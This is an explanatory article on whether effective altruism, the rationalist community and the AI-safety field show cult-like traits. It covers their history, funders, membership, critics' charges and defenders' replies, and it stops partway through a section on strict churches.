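# Cult-like dynamics and judgements of worth in effective altruism and the AI-safety community

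## Effective altruism, the rationalists and the AI-safety field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. The rationalist community is a looser group centred on the website LessWrong and the essays on clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Many rationalists worry that advanced AI could end humanity. The AI-safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The three communities overlap heavily but are distinct. Critics, including a fair number of members, say that people in these circles rank one another by usefulness to the cause, and that some of the circles behave like cults. Defenders reply that anyone handing out scarce money and jobs must choose between people, and that intensity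 alone doesn't make a group a cult.

### Two beginnings

The rationalists came first. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list, SL4, around 2001 and was often exasperated by correspondents who could not see what he thought obvious. He turned to AI-safety research, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to teach people to reason until there was a culture able to supply AI-safety researchers, and then return to the research. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong. It is slightly wrong to say that the rationalist and AI-safety communities later "came to overlap", because the rationalist community was in part a recruiting scheme for AI safety from the start.

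Effective altruism grew out of moral philosophy, with some help from people in finance. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if you would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you owe something similar to distant people dying of poverty. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, set up GiveWell to research charities full time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated how much good his own donations could do. One charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. In November 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members commit to giving away a substantial part of their income. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, 64 people joined in its first year.

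MacAskill and Benjamin Todd added a careers-advice project, 80,000 Hours, in February 2011. The two projects needed a shared legal entity to pay staff, and in December seventeen people voted on its name, choosing "Centre for Effective Altruism". Until then, the usual term for a person of this kind had been "super-hardcore do-gooder". The founders expected the Centre to remain a legal entity that the public never heard of.

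The Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA* credits this exercise with inventing the term. But in January 2003 a contributor to the SL4 wiki wrote an entry headed "EffectiveAltruism", which described work towards the Singularity, the expected arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, as the most effective altruism then available. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in 2007. He has since been modest about the credit, and two groups could easily have come up with the term independently. Still, people in both groups were asking early on how to do the most good, and one group already thought the answer was AI.

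They were soon meeting in person. In 2013 Leverage Research, an independent research organisation with rationalist ties, ran the first EA Summit, a seven-day event in the San Francisco Bay Area. Attendees included staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, as well as from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques in workshops, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI-safety institute where Yudkowsky works.

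### How AI became an altruist's cause

Effective altruists usually compare problems by how large they are, how much extra effort would help, and how few people are already working on them. In global health, this leads them to recommend things like bed nets and deworming pills. The same method can also lead to the much stranger conclusion that, if future people count and there could be a vast number of them, even a small cut in the risk of human extinction outweighs almost everything else. Giving the far future this kind of weight is called longtermism.

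*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on some sixty interviews with people in EA, AI safety and neighbouring fields. One graduate student in computer science said that the AI-safety arguments had at first conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but that thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of future lives, changed his mind. A research fellow at Oxford who was part of the community hoped, perhaps jokingly, that the whole thing was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

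In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed with many of its controversial views, but he knew little about AI, so he judged the institute by its people. He reasoned that people with rare insight and general rationality should be able to turn them into impressive achievements or affiliations, and he saw few of either. By 2016 he had come to think that no established field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than MIRI's staff and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His organisation went on to give MIRI $14 million. Both decisions rested on his assessment of particular people's minds. This was perhaps unavoidable in a field without credentials, but the habit continued after circumstances changed.

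The change was slower among ordinary members. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty. Five years later, 22% said they had switched to the long-term future or extinction risk since joining. More recently, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

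*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field's shared habits of thought, argues that effective altruists, rationalists and AI-safety researchers have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The evidence comes from web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This is a reasonable description of the core, but forums and careers advice are where one would expect the groups to overlap most, and a civil servant who evaluates models for a government institute may never have read Yudkowsky.

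### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives rough figures for the main sources of funding. The figures cover only AI safety, many are best guesses, and some money may be counted in two rows.

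| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
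| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation | $10 million | $20 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about three quarters of the listed money in 2025 and will supply a little under three fifths in 2026. Despite this decline, an applicant Coefficient turns down still has few other funders of similar size to approach. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 had already removed one.

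The same donors fund much of the movement itself. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure". He also said that the EA label now carries a lot of baggage and that many of his staff come from outside the EA world.

A new fund, Lightcone Commons, shows how closely effective altruism, the rationalists and the AI-safety field are connected. Oliver Habryka announced it in 2026. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference centre. The fund's first donors include Tallinn, Moskovitz and a fund that began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A rationalist institution will thus hand out effective altruists' money, much of it presumably for AI safety.

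### How many people, and which

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counts people who use its own programmes. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, put the totals for 2025 at 58,000 "exploring", 10,000 actively involved and 4,900 "committing to impact". Each figure includes the ones after it. Looking at three pages of the website is enough to count as "exploring". The main way to count as "committing to impact" is to attend EA Global, the movement's chief conference series, which admits people by application, so the last figure depends partly on whom CEA lets in.

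In an older estimate, also recorded on the EA Forum, the researcher David Moss put the community at about 2,300 highly engaged people in 2019 and between 4,700 and 10,000 people altogether. The movement is small on any of these counts.

The movement's latest survey, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 69% were men and 26% women. Three quarters were white. The median age was 31, up from 25 a decade earlier, and the share of undergraduates had fallen from 18% in 2020 to 9%. Among those who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. Seventy per cent leaned left, and nearly half were vegan or vegetarian. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because less engaged people probably answer less often, and about 40% fewer people answered the gender question than in 2022.

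In the survey, 42% of highly engaged respondents named full-time work on an important problem as their main way of doing good, compared with 12% of less engaged respondents, who more often gave money. Many people near the centre of the community therefore work for the cause as their job, so a colleague's poor opinion of them may affect their income.

The people who judge a member's worth sometimes include the member's landlord. Taillandier and colleagues list shared houses among the ordinary ways effective altruists meet, and rationalists have had group houses since the first, Benton House. Brennan, a rationalist, reports on troubled rationalist groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* and discloses that the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. A journalist would normally call that a conflict of interest, but it may be hard to find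 anybody well informed about this community who doesn't have one.

### Belonging without a membership card

In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) writes that "there is no such thing" as an EA membership card. Rao, a blogger who has had friends in these circles for almost twenty years and has grown alarmed at their influence, thinks arguing about who is a member is pointless. He would rather ask whose behaviour the ideas have shaped. That test covers people who have dropped the label for convenience, but it also covers people who never wanted it, and the critic decides who they are.

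The closest thing to formal membership is the pledge to give away 10% of one's income. About 10,000 people had taken it by the end of 2025, about 1,100 of them that year, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026). But the pledge doesn't get anyone a job or a place at a conference. People find out whether they belong from invitations, job offers, grants and what others say about them. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications, so it helps to be known to its staff.

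This informality means that nobody can expel a member, and anyone may read the essays, give to the charities and call themselves an effective altruist. It also means that a person who stops being invited has no formal decision to appeal against and may never learn whether anyone chose to exclude them.

### "Cult" and "high-demand group"

Sociologists of religion have used "cult" as a neutral technical term. In 1979, Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge defined a sect as a group that breaks away from an established religion, and a cult as one that brings something new into its society, whether its founders invented it or imported it. Christianity began as a cult by this definition. Sects and cults both live in some tension with the people around them.

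Hardly anyone outside the discipline uses "cult" that way. Since 1978, when more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the preacher Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, the word has suggested a domineering leader and ruined lives. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who gave the best-known definition in this sense, looked for a leader whom members come to worship, a programme of what he called thought reform, and exploitation of followers by those at the top.

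Most scholars of religion now prefer the term "new religious movement" to "cult". They object that calling a group a "cult" means condemning it before studying it, and that the term implies a theory of brainwashing that fieldwork has not supported well. When the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members newspapers called "Moonies", she found that the great majority of people who attended its recruiting workshops never joined.

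"High-demand group" fits a largely secular network of charities, research institutes and blogs better than "new religious movement" does. It means a group that asks for a large share of its members' time, money, loyalty and private life. Demand varies within a movement, so it helps to ask how much a particular house or employer wants from people and how easily they can refuse. Giving What We Can asks members for a tenth of their income, which is a real sacrifice, but it can see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers and doesn't require the rest to report. A person who works, lives and sleeps with colleagues from the same small circle is likely to find demands harder to refuse than a pledger does, whatever either of them believes about AI.

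The term "high-demand group" also leaves open whether the demands do harm. Brennan counts Benton House as a high-demand group that turned out basically functional. One resident, Mike Blume, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by telling himself that the future depended on his learning to program. He thinks nobody could keep that up forever, but he also remembers it as a big upswing in his life. Brennan calls the groups that went badly "dysfunctional" to avoid an argument over what counts as a cult. "High-demand group" risks being merely a polite substitute for "cult". The essay's headline uses "cults", and its standfirst introduces "high demand groups" with a knowing "shall we say". The term is useful only if the people using it also name the demands.

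### Inclusion and grace

In this setting, a judgement of worth is an assessment of how valuable a person is to the cause. It may be a score, an admissions decision, or just who gets listened to at dinner. It measures instrumental value, a person's value as a means to good results. Almost everyone in these communities would agree that people also have intrinsic value, or value in their own right. But people who routinely compare charities by lives improved per dollar can slip into comparing their friends in much the same way.

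Inclusion and grace might each soften such judgements. Inclusion means giving a person access to the events, jobs, funding and friendships. Grace, a word from Christian theology, here means regard that a person does not earn by achievement or lose by failing.

One hypothetical student group accepts everyone who turns up. Its organisers score each newcomer's promise in a spreadsheet and take the top few out to dinner. Within a month, everybody has a fair idea of their score. A second group runs a seminar with ten places and turns away thirty applicants, including an old friend of the organiser. He tells her frankly that other applications were stronger. On Saturday he helps her move house, as he had promised, and neither of them had doubted that he would.

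She has lost a place in a seminar, whereas the low scorers in the first group have lost something else, which admitting more people would not restore.

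## Is the movement a cult? The charge and the answer

Critics who call effective altruism a cult think the movement finds idealistic students, gives them the mission of saving the world, and then supplies their work, their friends and their idea of a good life, until leaving would mean losing nearly everything. This complaint goes beyond the way members rank one another. The charge has also reached people with no stake in the matter. *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026), a September podcast episode from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, spent half an hour on the movement.

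### The charge

The most persistent advocate of the charge is Émile Torres, a philosopher and former effective altruist who made the case at length in the December 2025 essay *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult*. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) argues that the movement's problems begin with its leaders. Sam Bankman-Fried had lunch with MacAskill in 2012 and left persuaded that he should earn a lot of money and give it away, even if that meant working somewhere immoral. He went on to found FTX and is now serving 25 years in prison. In September 2026, Torres alleged that MacAskill and others deliberately spread a false story about Bankman-Fried's modest habits while Bankman-Fried was living in a $35 million penthouse. This is not a court's finding, and MacAskill may have believed the story.

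Torres also likens the leaders to televangelists, because the charity that houses the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* estimates that the same money would have saved 3,458 people from malaria. The article lists the purchase alongside a castle in the Czech Republic, a 2023 Time report of sexual harassment and abuse in a group house, and the community's fondness for polyamory, and says it is hard to look at them together without thinking "cult".

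Luxury for leaders is a reasonable concern. But in the groups most people think of as cults, the followers pay for it, whereas Bankman-Fried paid for the Czech castle. Effective altruists were also known earlier for living like students and donating the rest of their income, which a critic could have called cultish just as easily. If both luxury and frugality can count as evidence of a cult, the charge needs some other test.

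Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, focuses more on religion than on money. He wrote a week after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had put AI safety on the front pages, and he wanted readers to know where the warnings came from. In his account, the rationalists have a founding teacher, a set of scriptures, a feast day and a Harry Potter fan fiction that brings in converts. He adds that their marriages and feuds extend into the organisations that now ask for the public's trust. Some of the resemblance to a religion comes from Duncan's choice of words, since calling a founder a prophet and his readers apostles makes a group sound like a church. His point about marriages and feuds is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary.

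*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) alleges that a sex cult around Yudkowsky is the field's real centre and that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a "smokescreen" for it. This too is an essayist's allegation, published in October 2026, with no court ruling behind it. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who also uses the phrase "sex cult" but calls Yudkowsky a good man in the same exchange. The smokescreen argument is also flawed, because a researcher would count as evidence for the cult whether they lived in a Berkeley group house or lived in London and had never met any of these people.

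The charge is most persuasive when the features are taken together. A student of nineteen might go to a campus talk and come home with a free book by one of the movement's founders. She joins a discussion group, and the organisers pay for her to travel to a conference. At twenty-one she pledges a tenth of her income for the rest of her working life. The movement's careers advisers help her find a job at a charity funded by the movement's donors, and she moves in with colleagues and starts dating one of them. They talk about "x-risk" (threats to humanity's survival) and "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance that AI will bring catastrophe), and her old friends can't follow. She believes that she is one of a few thousand people trying to save the world. Nobody has ordered her to do any of this, but if she stops believing in the cause at twenty-six, she could lose her salary, her home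 and her boyfriend in the same month.

Few people become fully committed, and the first step usually looks dull. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes cheap pizza, students comparing career plans and a president having trouble with his slides at the opening meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived club. This is only weak evidence that the movement is not a cult, since a recruiting meeting for almost anything looks harmless. It does suggest that coercion, if it exists, is more likely to be found among people who have been involved for several years.

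### The Berkeley Solstice

The movement's ritual is less like that of an ordinary student society. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference centre, invented a holiday called Secular Solstice in 2011 and first tried it with nineteen friends in a New York apartment. He intended it as a midwinter festival for atheists in general, but it has become mainly a rationalist one, with versions in several countries. He has described his own role, in earnest, as that of a "village priest".

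On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a music venue in Berkeley for the Bay Area's Secular Solstice, with a live band and the 28-member Bayesian Choir, named after the mathematician Thomas Bayes. Royster reported in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that the chandeliers dimmed a little with each darker song or speech. Arnold had warned people on LessWrong that they would be looking at human extinction "in nearmode", a rationalist term for thinking of something as concrete and close. At the darkest point he sat on the edge of the stage and told the audience, his voice breaking, that he didn't think they were going to make it. The lights came up again during songs of defiance. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

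Duncan thinks the evening gave people what religions have always given them, including a place to face the fact that they will die. He is surely right, and some of the organisers would agree. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works on policy at Google and helps direct the choir, told Royster that it felt sacred to her. But a church's Advent service may also have a choir, candles and readings about the end of the world. A ritual becomes sinister when people can't stay away or can't say afterwards that they disliked it.

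On that score the Solstice does fairly well. Tchetchetkine told a reporter, under her own name, that she was "not as doomy as Ray". The organisers collected feedback, and a small minority said they had felt alienated or annoyed. Arnold wrote afterwards that making AI pessimism the theme every year would be unhealthy. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, was one of several people who spoke briefly towards the end about living in a possibly doomed world. He said that going insane because the world is ending is "a skill issue". The remark was harsh, given that some people in the room were frightened, but he wasn't talking like a messiah.

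The Solstice does have insiders and outsiders. One attendee, Amanda Luce, had worried that an AI-focused Solstice would shut out newcomers, then decided afterwards that the service had been "for us". A Christian who had attended the Solstice made some criticisms of it in a LessWrong post, *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*. A commenter replied that rejecting faith was an unofficial test of full membership, and that hostility to religion was a feature of the community. One commenter doesn't set the community's policy, but a devout Muslim who works on AI safety might reasonably wonder how welcome she would be.

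### What newcomers heard

Cults have a reputation for hiding their real teaching from recruits until it is awkward to back out. Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* that effective altruism did something similar. On this account, the movement always had a public version, about giving to charities that help the world's poorest people, and a core version, about AI, extinction and the long-term future, which members discussed mainly on their own forums. Phrases such as "doing the most good" covered both, so a newcomer could join for the public version and later find that the same phrases also referred to the core one.

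Gleiberman followed the movement online for four years without taking part and based the paper's findings on 4,836 texts. She shows that Ord was already working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and then often came to accept the arguments about extinction. Nick Beckstead, who helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, was writing about existential risk while presenting himself to journalists as a campaigner against poverty.

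She also dealt with the movement's public relations directly. In October 2022 she asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey. Someone there replied by asking why she needed to know. She explained, got no further answer, and eventually obtained the title deeds from the land registry.

Gleiberman's chronology is convincing, and people should stop claiming that billionaires diverted a bed-net movement to AI around 2020. It is less clear whether anyone planned the ambiguity. Gleiberman didn't interview members, because she expected guarded answers, so she has to infer their strategy from what they wrote. People with one popular cause and one strange one will naturally mention the popular one on television, as politicians often do. Gleiberman also classifies people in a way that protects her thesis, by counting those who think the movement is about poverty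 as "grassroots" and partly outside it. She does allow that some deeply involved members still put poverty or animals first.

The comparison with secret teaching fails in one important way, because the "core" material is public. Gleiberman read it on websites, free and without creating an account. Our nineteen-year-old could have done the same on the evening of the campus talk. She probably wouldn't have, and an organiser who cared about her choice would have mentioned AI before the second lunch. The delay is a real fault, and the remedy is to be frank with recruits.

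The public version doesn't look like a front, either. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives, most of them young children's. Gleiberman herself has no doubt that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good. Their sincerity rules out the simplest version of the cult charge, that the movement is a con, but it doesn't clear them of the charge altogether, because plenty of cult leaders have been sincere.

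### The answer

Defenders usually begin by saying that joining takes no oath, fee or initiation, and that anyone can leave. Torres left, and has attacked the movement in public for years. Our 26-year-old would still hesitate to leave, even though nobody sends enforcers after people who do.

Some effective altruists argue that the movement differs from a cult in why it is hard to leave. A group that is hard to leave can ask more of its members, in work, conformity or tolerance of bad behaviour. A cult makes leaving hard deliberately, by moving recruits somewhere remote and cutting them off from their families. Effective altruists mostly make it hard for themselves, because they like one another's company and have trouble finding similar company elsewhere. This seems right, and it makes a large moral difference, though it makes less difference to how trapped a person feels.

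The defence is stronger on leadership. *Common Properties of Potentially Destructive and Dangerous Cults* (Brailey, 2007) gives a list by the psychologist Margaret Singer that starts with a leader whom members regard as the supreme authority, with no appeal to anyone outside. Effective altruism has two obvious candidates for such a leader, Yudkowsky and MacAskill, and they disagree in public. Yudkowsky's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known statement of the case that AI will probably kill everybody. Olvera points out that MacAskill found the book and its arguments disappointing.

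Gyges's own evidence of Yudkowsky's enormous influence helps the defence here. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start that company, and thinks Yudkowsky has done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Yudkowsky regards this outcome as a catastrophe. His most powerful readers went on to build what he was warning them about, so they can hardly be called obedient followers.

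Brennan, who is closer to the movement, reaches a similar view. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from the group houses and conference centres, spends his time with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. But Brennan adds that many people who arrive through Yudkowsky's essays want to be in a cult, in the sense that they want an authority they can trust. A leader's reluctance is therefore only a partial safeguard, because someone less reluctant may become that authority in a smaller group. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (2009), Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't tell from the inside whether long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense or because he had "developed creepy mind-control powers".

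Members also criticise the movement constantly and in public. They have posted essays on the EA Forum about how much it resembles a cult and what to do about it, and Brennan's investigation appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that began under the same parent charity as the Centre for Effective Altruism. A high-control group would not normally allow this. A movement can be proud of its openness and still ignore its critics. That would be a serious failing, but many universities share it, and it would not make the movement a cult.

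Torres has a wider theory that effective altruism belongs to a single ideology, which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named TESCREAL, after transhumanism, rationalism, longtermism and four other creeds. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) describes Torres and other scholars who see these creeds as connected parts of something like a faith. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs must hold the rest, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become a machine. Asterisk is hardly neutral, but its logic is sound. Even if effective altruists did share an ideology, that wouldn't show that anyone was controlling them.

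Finally, defenders say that other respectable groups do most of the same things, an argument Yudkowsky made in *Cultish Countercultishness* (2007). Political parties teach members to suspect the motives of outside critics. Failed start-ups take years of people's lives and leave them with nothing. Some religious orders take all of a person's money and keep them in seclusion, which people call religion because it has gone on for centuries. Yudkowsky suspects that most people who ask nervously whether something is a cult are really afraid of looking weird to their friends.

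He is right that none of these features is enough to make a group a cult. But his comparison with monasteries may help the critics more than he intended. Monastic communities have had a long time to learn what goes wrong when people live, work and worship together. A novice typically spends a year or more under a published rule before taking any vows, and the abbot has superiors. In a start-up, employment law protects the staff. Six people who rent a house together in Berkeley because they want to save the world, with one of them managing two of the others, have made a fairly similar arrangement without these safeguards.

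### A checklist, item by item

After FTX collapsed, an effective altruist on the EA Forum scored the movement against a common checklist of fourteen cult characteristics, giving up to one point for each. The total was 3.9 out of 14. The table shows the scores, with the checklist's wording shortened, and the last column lists some ordinary groups that would also score points.

| Characteristic | Score | Ordinary groups that would score |
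|---|---|---|
| Unquestioning commitment to a living leader | 0 | Some start-ups and parties |
| Preoccupation with new members | 1 | Parties, churches, unions |
| Preoccupation with making money | 0.8 | Companies, many charities |
| Punishment or discouragement of dissent | 0 | Armies, some companies |
| Mind-numbing practices that suppress doubt | 0 | Very few |
| Leaders who dictate how members think, dress or marry | 0 | Monasteries, armies |
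| Claims to a special status or mission | 0.5 | Churches, elite universities |
| Us-against-them thinking | 0.1 | Parties, football supporters |
| A leader who answers to no outside authority | 0 | Very few |
| Ends that justify means members once thought wrong | 0.5 | Parties, intelligence services |
| Leaders who use guilt to control members | 0 | Some churches |
| Members who cut off family and drop earlier goals | 0 | Enclosed religious orders |
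| Inordinate time spent on the group | 1 | Start-ups, law firms |
| Pressure to live or socialise only with members | 0 | Monasteries, armies |

Recruitment, money and time account for 2.8 of the 3.9 points. Any group that badly wants something done will pursue these, and a mayoral campaign would score about as high. The verdict depends on the items about control, such as whether leaders punish dissent, run members' private lives, separate them from their families and answer to no outside authority. The scorer gave zero for all of these.

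Other people on the forum disputed several of the marks. One thought the movement should score above zero for devotion to a leader, since some members had owned stickers about what Bankman-Fried would do. The scorer hadn't known about the stickers, and planned to count hero worship of Yudkowsky in a separate score for the rationalists. Someone else wanted at least a quarter of a point for guilt, and no more than a quarter for believing that the ends justify the means. A third person suggested 0.2 for discouraging dissent, after reading claims that senior scholars had pressured a critic. If the scorer had accepted every objection that included a number, the total would have risen to 4.1.

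The decision to count the rationalists separately probably matters more than any of these adjustments. Gyges would count Yudkowsky's admirers with everybody else. The choice of list also matters. A LessWrong reader who tried a shorter list, drawn from Eileen Barker's work on new religions, thought two to four of its six criteria fitted LessWrong. That is a third to two thirds of the available points, compared with little more than a quarter on the longer list.

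The zeros describe the movement as a whole, and some would be hard to defend for every part of it. Nobody at the Centre for Effective Altruism tells members to live only with other members, but someone who works for an AI-safety charity and shares a house with four colleagues lives that way anyway, and she may well have dropped her earlier plans for the cause. An average over thousands of pledgers, most of whom do little more than set up a monthly donation, is weak evidence about households like hers.

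Adding up the points is a mistake in any case, because it gives a recruiting drive the same weight as a purge. A household whose leader punishes dissent, chooses members' partners and makes them stop speaking to their parents would score only 3 if it did nothing else on the list, and so would rank as less of a cult than effective altruism.

### "How much cultishness and where?"

The effective altruist who scored the movement was following a rationalist tradition older than LessWrong or the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky's *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007) starts from a press allegation that Wikipedia's senior administrators had a secret mailing list and were obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will slide towards worship of its leaders and hostility to outsiders because its members are human, so there was no need to look for a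 special flaw in people who want to organise the world's knowledge. He thought that a group must work continuously to resist this slide, even if its cause is worthy or is called "rationality".

So he thought people should ask "How much cultishness and where?" and that it was a mistake to ask whether a group is a cult. His example was science, where one can check whether journals favour famous authors, whether reviewers know whose paper they are reading, and how much hiding the authors' names helps.

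This warning from an insider has aged well. His readers soon asked for a way to measure cultishness, and one proposed a "cultometer". Another wondered whether people who argue about bias all day become more honest or merely better at rationalising, which is still a good question about the EA Forum. The idea is now usually reduced to the remark that cultishness is a spectrum. Effective altruists often say this, and it is true, but it does little to settle the charge, because a critic can find some cultishness in any group and a defender can always reply that other organisations, such as the Labour Party, have some too.

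The remark also implies that there is only one thing to measure. The checklist suggests at least two, how much a group asks of people and what happens to those who refuse, and these can vary separately. A strict monastery that lets unhappy monks go home asks for nearly everything and punishes nobody, while a bullying boss may ask for very little outside office hours and make life miserable for anyone who objects. Effective altruism, taken as a whole, asks a good deal of its keenest members and does rather little to those who refuse. A single score hides the difference between demands and punishment, which is the difference a prospective member most needs to know about.

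Yudkowsky's theory went further than the idea that cultishness is a spectrum. He called it an "attractor", a state that groups tend to fall into. On this view, a group with a few cultish features will pick up more unless somebody resists. If he is right, even harmless enthusiasm for recruiting and long hours deserves watching in a group that controls nobody. But his comparisons with air conditioners and entropy are only analogies. A reader pointed out at the time that the comparison with entropy holds strictly only if there are more possible cultish groups than sane ones. Testing the theory would require records of many groups over many years, including groups too uneventful to make the news.

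How much people lose by leaving is a better reason to think the two things are connected. Someone who has given most of their life to a group stands to lose most of what they have by leaving it, and a leader who later wants to bully members can use that threat. This need not happen, but it would explain why the darkest stories from around the movement, such as those about Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, come from small groups and not from the mailing list of Giving What We Can.

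Yudkowsky also thought that if a group deprives people of sleep or threatens dissenters with beatings, a newcomer shouldn't join, whether or not anyone calls it a cult. Most cases are less clear. Someone thinking of moving into a particular house would learn more by asking whose name is on the lease, whether any housemate sets another's pay, and whether the housemates still have dinner with the last person who moved out than by asking whether the movement is a cult.

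## Strict selection or open doors

People who think effective altruism is too much like a cult usually want it to be easier to join and easier to leave. But some economists of religion argue that a group that demands a lot, and puts some people off, can serve its remaining members better than one that takes anybody. Effective altruists have mostly had this argument about EA Global, because CEA decides who may attend.

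### What an admissions bar is for

The scarcest thing at a professional conference is the time of the people everybody wants to meet. An expert on pandemics who flies in for the weekend might have room for twenty half-hour conversations. If 1,500 people attend, perhaps sixty will ask to meet her, thirty of them with a good reason; if 10,000 attend, perhaps 400 will ask, fifty of them with a good reason. She can't read 400 profiles properly, so she will probably meet the people she has already heard of.

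Selection can therefore make senior people more approachable. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular rationalist blogger, proposed abolishing the conference's admissions process in *Open EA Global* (2022). One attendee commented beneath the essay that they took more meetings with strangers because CEA had vetted the attendees. They had sometimes booked so many meetings that they were worn out for days afterwards, and had skipped some years for that reason.

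Shared goals also save time. Two people who both think extinction is a serious risk can go straight to discussing which research to fund. They may also speak more frankly about a funder or a failing project than they would in front of a journalist. But a shared goal is not evidence of honesty. Bankman-Fried had the right goals, as far as anyone could tell, and would almost certainly have met any standard that CEA set before 2022.

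This limits what selection can do about bad actors. Keeping out somebody who harassed people last year is easy to defend, but an open conference could do that too, with only a list of names. Eli Nathan, who ran EA Global at the time, told Alexander that the process also helps CEA screen out applicants who seem likely to cause problems. Predicting that from an application form is much harder than checking a list.

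Nathan's main reasons were about the quality of conversation. Attendees consistently told CEA that one-to-one meetings were the most valuable part of the event, and he thought newcomers were often better off learning the basics first, just as he would want to know how machine learning works before going to a machine-learning conference. He added that very involved people are less eager to attend an unselective event, but find this hard to admit in public because it sounds elitist.

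In November 2022 CEA said more bluntly that it runs its programmes for the good they do in the world, not for the sake of the movement's members, so some members will be disappointed. It acknowledged that its judgements were subjective, including those about what an applicant would add to the social environment, and that reasonable people could disagree with them. It also said that people who work in ordinary jobs and donate had "historically been the lifeblood of EA", but that EA Global was mostly geared towards people making other kinds of decisions. A donor might find this rather cold, but it is at least candid, and it commits CEA to defending the bar by its results.

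### Why strict churches are strong

Churches that ban coffee or dancing have often grown while more lenient ones shrank, even though such bans seem only to burden members. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, offers one reason for these rules. Unlike a conference organiser, who can read an application, a church has no reliable way to find out how devout a newcomer is.

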